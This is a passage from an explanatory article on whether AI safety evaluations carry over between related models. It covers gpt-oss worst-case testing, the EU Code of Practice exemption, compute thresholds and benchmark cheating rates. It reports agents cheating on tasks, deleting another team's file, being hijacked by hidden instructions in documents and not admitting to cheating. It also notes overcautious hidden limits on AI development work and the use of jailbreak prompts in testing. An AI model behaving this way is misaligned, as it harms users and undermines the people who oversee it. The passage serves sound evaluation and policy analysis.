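OpenAI's test measured what its own staff could get gpt-oss-120b to do in 2025. Anyone who downloaded the model can still train it with methods invented later, or on answers from newer and stronger models, so the worst case gets worse over time even though the released weights stay the same.

OpenAI also tested whether gpt-oss-120b would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found that the retrained version generally did better than DeepSeek R1, then the strongest open model available. Before OpenAI finished the assessment, two more Chinese open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out. OpenAI found that they were competitive with its retrained model and concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b would add little to what open models could already do in biology.

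OpenAI tested its own model more strictly than the others in at least one of these comparisons, a set of long questions about biological threats. It gave gpt-oss web access and harmful training, while the rivals got only jailbreak prompts to stop them refusing. This makes the conclusion more convincing, because the rivals would probably have scored higher with the same preparation.

Comparison with existing open models is risky as a general rule for releases, though. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of some dangerous skill, and companies treat a gain of up to 3 points as insignificant. After ten releases, the best open model could score 80 even though every release passed. The High threshold stays fixed, so a provider needs both tests and should base the final decision on that threshold.

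A worst-case test can be useful for closed models too. Outsiders can't freely retrain a cheap closed model, but they may jailbreak it. The provider can test a version without refusals or classifiers to estimate what a jailbreak would give them. This is more informative than testing the finished product, where a low score may reflect safeguards that somebody later defeats.

### Relying on a larger sibling's results

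OpenAI ran its worst-case test on gpt-oss-120b only and released the smaller gpt-oss-20b alongside it. The implicit argument is that if the large model is below High, a model one-sixth its size from the same family must be too. For most skills that is reasonable, but the gap between the two depends heavily on the task:

| Test, at the highest reasoning setting | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
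| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond, no tools) | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| Difficult health conversations (HealthBench Hard) | 30.0% | 10.8% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 62.4% | 60.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025, with tools) | 97.9% | 98.7% |

The smaller model knows much less than the larger one, so the larger model's safety results probably carry over to it for biology, where detailed knowledge matters. They are less likely to carry over for hacking, which is closer to software repair, where the two models are nearly equal. The larger model therefore has to be below the risk threshold by more than any advantage the smaller one might have.

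A related model's refusals are harder to predict than its skills. In OpenAI's tests of realistic conversations, gpt-oss-20b was weaker than the closed o4-mini at avoiding illicit or violent content, although both gpt-oss models did well overall. Chang and colleagues' twin study found that new safety data had a larger effect on which jailbreaks worked than a new pretraining run did.

Inferring one model's behavior from a relative's is most reliable when their weights are identical. Anthropic inferred the alignment of Fable 5, meaning how far it behaves as its developer and users intend, from that of Mythos 5. The two are one model with different safeguards, so a tendency to deceive or sabotage found in one would almost certainly exist in the other. But the inference doesn't cover the parts that differ, such as how well Fable 5's classifiers work or how Opus 4.8 behaves when it takes over a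 blocked request. Safeguards can also create problems, as with the hidden limits on AI development work that Anthropic first built into Fable 5.

OpenAI rated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High for both biology and cybersecurity, not just the flagship Sol. This is the more cautious approach, because a provider that treats a cheaper model as dangerous doesn't have to prove how much weaker it is. However, customers of the cheaper model may face more refusals than its abilities justify. The rating also shows how quickly small models have improved, since a year earlier OpenAI tried and failed to get gpt-oss-120b to that level.

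### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

European rules give an official role to the argument that a model is safe because it is related to a safe one. Providers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, covers the most advanced general-purpose models. It lets a provider skip some obligations for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the chapter's process.

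The provider makes this comparison separately for each kind of serious risk. It needs a reference model whose risks it has assessed as acceptable under the Code, or one that was on the market before the Code appeared, and it must know that model well. A new model then qualifies if it meets these conditions:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
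2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
3. The provider knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk.

*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, notes that a provider typically has this information only about its own models. So in practice the rule mostly benefits families of related models. A company could assess its flagship in full and use it as the reference for every cheaper version.

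A qualifying model doesn't need an independent external evaluation, and its provider doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The provider still has to assess the model's risks itself and report to the EU's AI Office.

The exemption saves duplicated work, and outside evaluators are scarce, so it makes sense to send them to the most capable models. The third condition is the weak point because it depends on what the provider knows. Lightweight benchmarks mostly measure skill, so a cheaper student will usually pass them. If the provider never checks whether the student is easier to jailbreak or more inclined to cheat, it will know of no difference, and the student will qualify to skip the outside evaluation that might have found one.

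### American laws count computing power

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and other changes to an earlier model, but the definition has no separate rule for distillation. A small model pruned from a large one, like Meta's, might therefore inherit the large model's total. A student model trained from scratch might count only its own training and so fall outside the definition, however much it had learned from its teacher.

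Such thresholds can miss models that providers themselves consider worth testing. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s to train gpt-oss-120b. Even at the chips' full rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, this comes to about 7.5 × 10^24 operations, which is less than a tenth of California's threshold and below the 10^25 at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter worry instead that hundreds of models will soon pass 10^25 when only a few are at the frontier. Both problems arise because the amount of computation used in training is a poor measure of capability, especially for distilled models.

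The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered frontier models and any model distilled from one using more than $5 million of computing. It would have applied whether the distilled model was made by the same company or by a rival. The governor signed the act that December on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the June wording may not match what providers must do when the act takes effect in January 2027.

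### How different are models from one provider?

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results that allow a rough check on the argument from kinship. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives further results, which are included here:

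| Provider | Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a customer who judged Gemini 3.8 Flash by Gemini 4 Neon would be badly wrong. But Flash belongs to both an earlier generation and a cheaper line, and the table can't separate the effects of generation and product line. Anthropic's figures suggest that generation matters a lot, since Opus fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between versions 5 and 5.5. Within the Gemini 4 generation, the range is much narrower, from 8.0% to 19.5%, but the highest figure is still more than twice the lowest.

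How similar related models are also depends on the behaviour. Gray Swan tested how often hidden instructions in a document or web page could hijack an agent. According to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the two lowest rates, 2.3% and 2.5%, after 15 different attacks. A provider could reasonably expect similar resistance in a close relative of these two, but would need to test for cheating separately.

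The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found smaller differences when it looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models. The publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs, and the restricted Mythos Preview in 7.8%. All five were leading models when they came out, so these results are little evidence of how small, cheap models behave. AISI also found that the models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time, so asking them would not have been a good substitute for watching them.

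A small measured difference is also weak evidence that two models are equally safe. Faisal reports that Gray Swan's interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 could easily differ despite their tie. Suppose two models each cheat in 4% of 125 independent runs. The standard error of the difference is about 2.5 percentage points, so the cheaper model's true rate could still be about 4 points higher, roughly double the other model's. To rule out a gap of more than about 1 point with 95% confidence, the provider would need around 2,000 runs of each model.
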